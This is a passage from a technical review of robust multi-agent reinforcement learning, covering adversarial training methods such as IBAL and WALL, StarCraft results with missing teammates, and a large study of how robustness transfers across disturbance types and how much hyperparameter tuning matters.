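RARL's most useful result was that training against pushes also helped robots cope with changed masses and friction. WALL's success against random and evolved attacks is a similar but more modest result for teams, because those attacks override actions, as the training attacks did. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger change by removing some teammates entirely.

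The IBAL method splits the team into two random groups at the start of each episode and attacks the links between them. It hides each group from the other and sometimes overrides the smaller group's actions, choosing those with the least mutual information with the other group's actions. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing helps predict another. If two soldiers always shoot at the same one of two targets, chosen at random, their actions have one bit of mutual information, compared with none if they choose independently. The overrides can become more frequent as the team's success rate rises.

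In StarCraft battles with one or two soldiers missing, most other methods did much worse than usual, while IBAL remained effective. With one soldier missing, IBAL won 88% of battles on a map with eight identical soldiers and 89% on a map with mixed units. Soldiers also learned to move towards a healer that an attack had driven away, then return to the fight. However, a missing soldier is an easier case than a traitor because it does no damage to its own team.

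The kind of attack used in training again made a large difference. When IBAL distorted the selected observations in the most misleading direction instead of hiding them, the win rate with one soldier missing fell to 38.5% on the first map and 77.6% on the second. WALL did well against its own attack but much worse against IBAL's.

The main comparison includes ROMANCE and WALL, but not RARL or RAP. It includes a team trained against a single learned attacker, but that attacker distorts observations in a different way, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using varied attackers. There is also no version with a fixed split of the team, which would show how much the random groups contribute.

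### What generalised in 82,620 experiments

The broadest evidence on transfer comes from Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained teams on 18 tasks based on robot hands, quadrotor swarms, traffic lights and power grids. They used three learning algorithms and changed one setting at a time, such as the learning rate, to produce 34 versions per task. They trained each version with five seeds and evaluated each trained team in 27 ways, for a total of 82,620 experiments.

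One of the 27 evaluations had no disturbance. The others used 13 disturbances:

- **Observations** (six): random noise, a simple calculated attack and a learned attack, each applied either to all agents or to one.
- **Actions** (six): a random policy, a simple worst-case policy and a learned attack policy, again for all agents or one.
- **Environment** (one): the worst result over 50 trials with changed physical quantities, such as mass.

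Li, Mao and colleagues measured robustness as the return while a disturbance continues, and resilience as the return after it has stopped and left the team in a bad position. For example, a robust power grid keeps running through voltage fluctuations, and a resilient one restarts quickly after a blackout.

Robustness to one kind of disturbance was a poor guide to robustness to another. Scores correlated much less across observation, action and environment disturbances than within each kind. Rankings also differed significantly between disturbing one agent and disturbing all of them. The tests show lower correlations between these categories, not zero correlations, although the researchers call the categories uncorrelated.

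Under mild disturbances, the teams that did best in normal conditions also tended to be the most robust, but this link weakened as the disturbances did more damage. A designer can therefore concentrate on ordinary performance if only small errors are a concern, but needs to train for sabotage, or at least test for it, if that is a concern too.

The study shows that a team that resists one disturbance may not resist another. It does not directly test whether adversarial training against one disturbance helps with another, because all of these teams trained without deliberate attacks. Comparing the algorithms comes closer to a test. MADDPG, which adds random noise to its actions throughout training, resisted action disturbances better than MAPPO and HAPPO, but those two coped better with distorted observations. This fits the idea that practice helps mainly with disturbances of the same kind,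 though the algorithms also differ in other ways.

The disturbances to a single agent were also much milder than a takeover. In an attack on one agent's actions, the hostile policy had a weight of 0.2, compared with 1 for a fully compromised teammate. Training against disturbances to all agents may generalise even less well to a fully compromised teammate, but the study did not test that.

Transfer to unseen attacks can't be proved without assuming something about how the attacks are related. In Sun and Wang's proof, a team's experience with one attack can be identical in two games that have different weak points. There was a physical reason to expect some transfer in RARL, since extra friction acts like a force on the foot. The designer of a team needs a comparable reason, such as that a hidden teammate resembles a missing one.

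### How much ordinary tuning matters

Li, Mao and colleagues also found that ordinary training settings mattered more than the choice of algorithm in half of the 18 tasks. Choosing the best settings for each task raised normal performance by 53% on average, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60%, without any adversary in training. The same settings improved ERNIE, an existing robust training method, by 89%, 66% and 83% on the same three measures.

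It helped to have the critic learn faster than the policies. It also helped to save the best version of a team during training instead of the last one, because robustness can keep changing after normal performance has levelled off. Sharing one network among all agents, a common way to speed up learning, reduced all three scores on average, although it helped when the agents were alike.

The gains for ordinary teams are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the settings using the same three scores they reported. This is less of a concern for the ERNIE result, because they chose its settings on other teams.

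Differences this large make it harder to compare robust methods. Lee, Hwang and colleagues searched for the best number, length and breadth of Wolfpack attacks but ran the competing methods with their published settings. Tuning may explain part of WALL's lead, especially where it is only a few points. It is less likely to explain the 34-point gap between WALL and ROMANCE under the Wolfpack attack, which only WALL had trained against.
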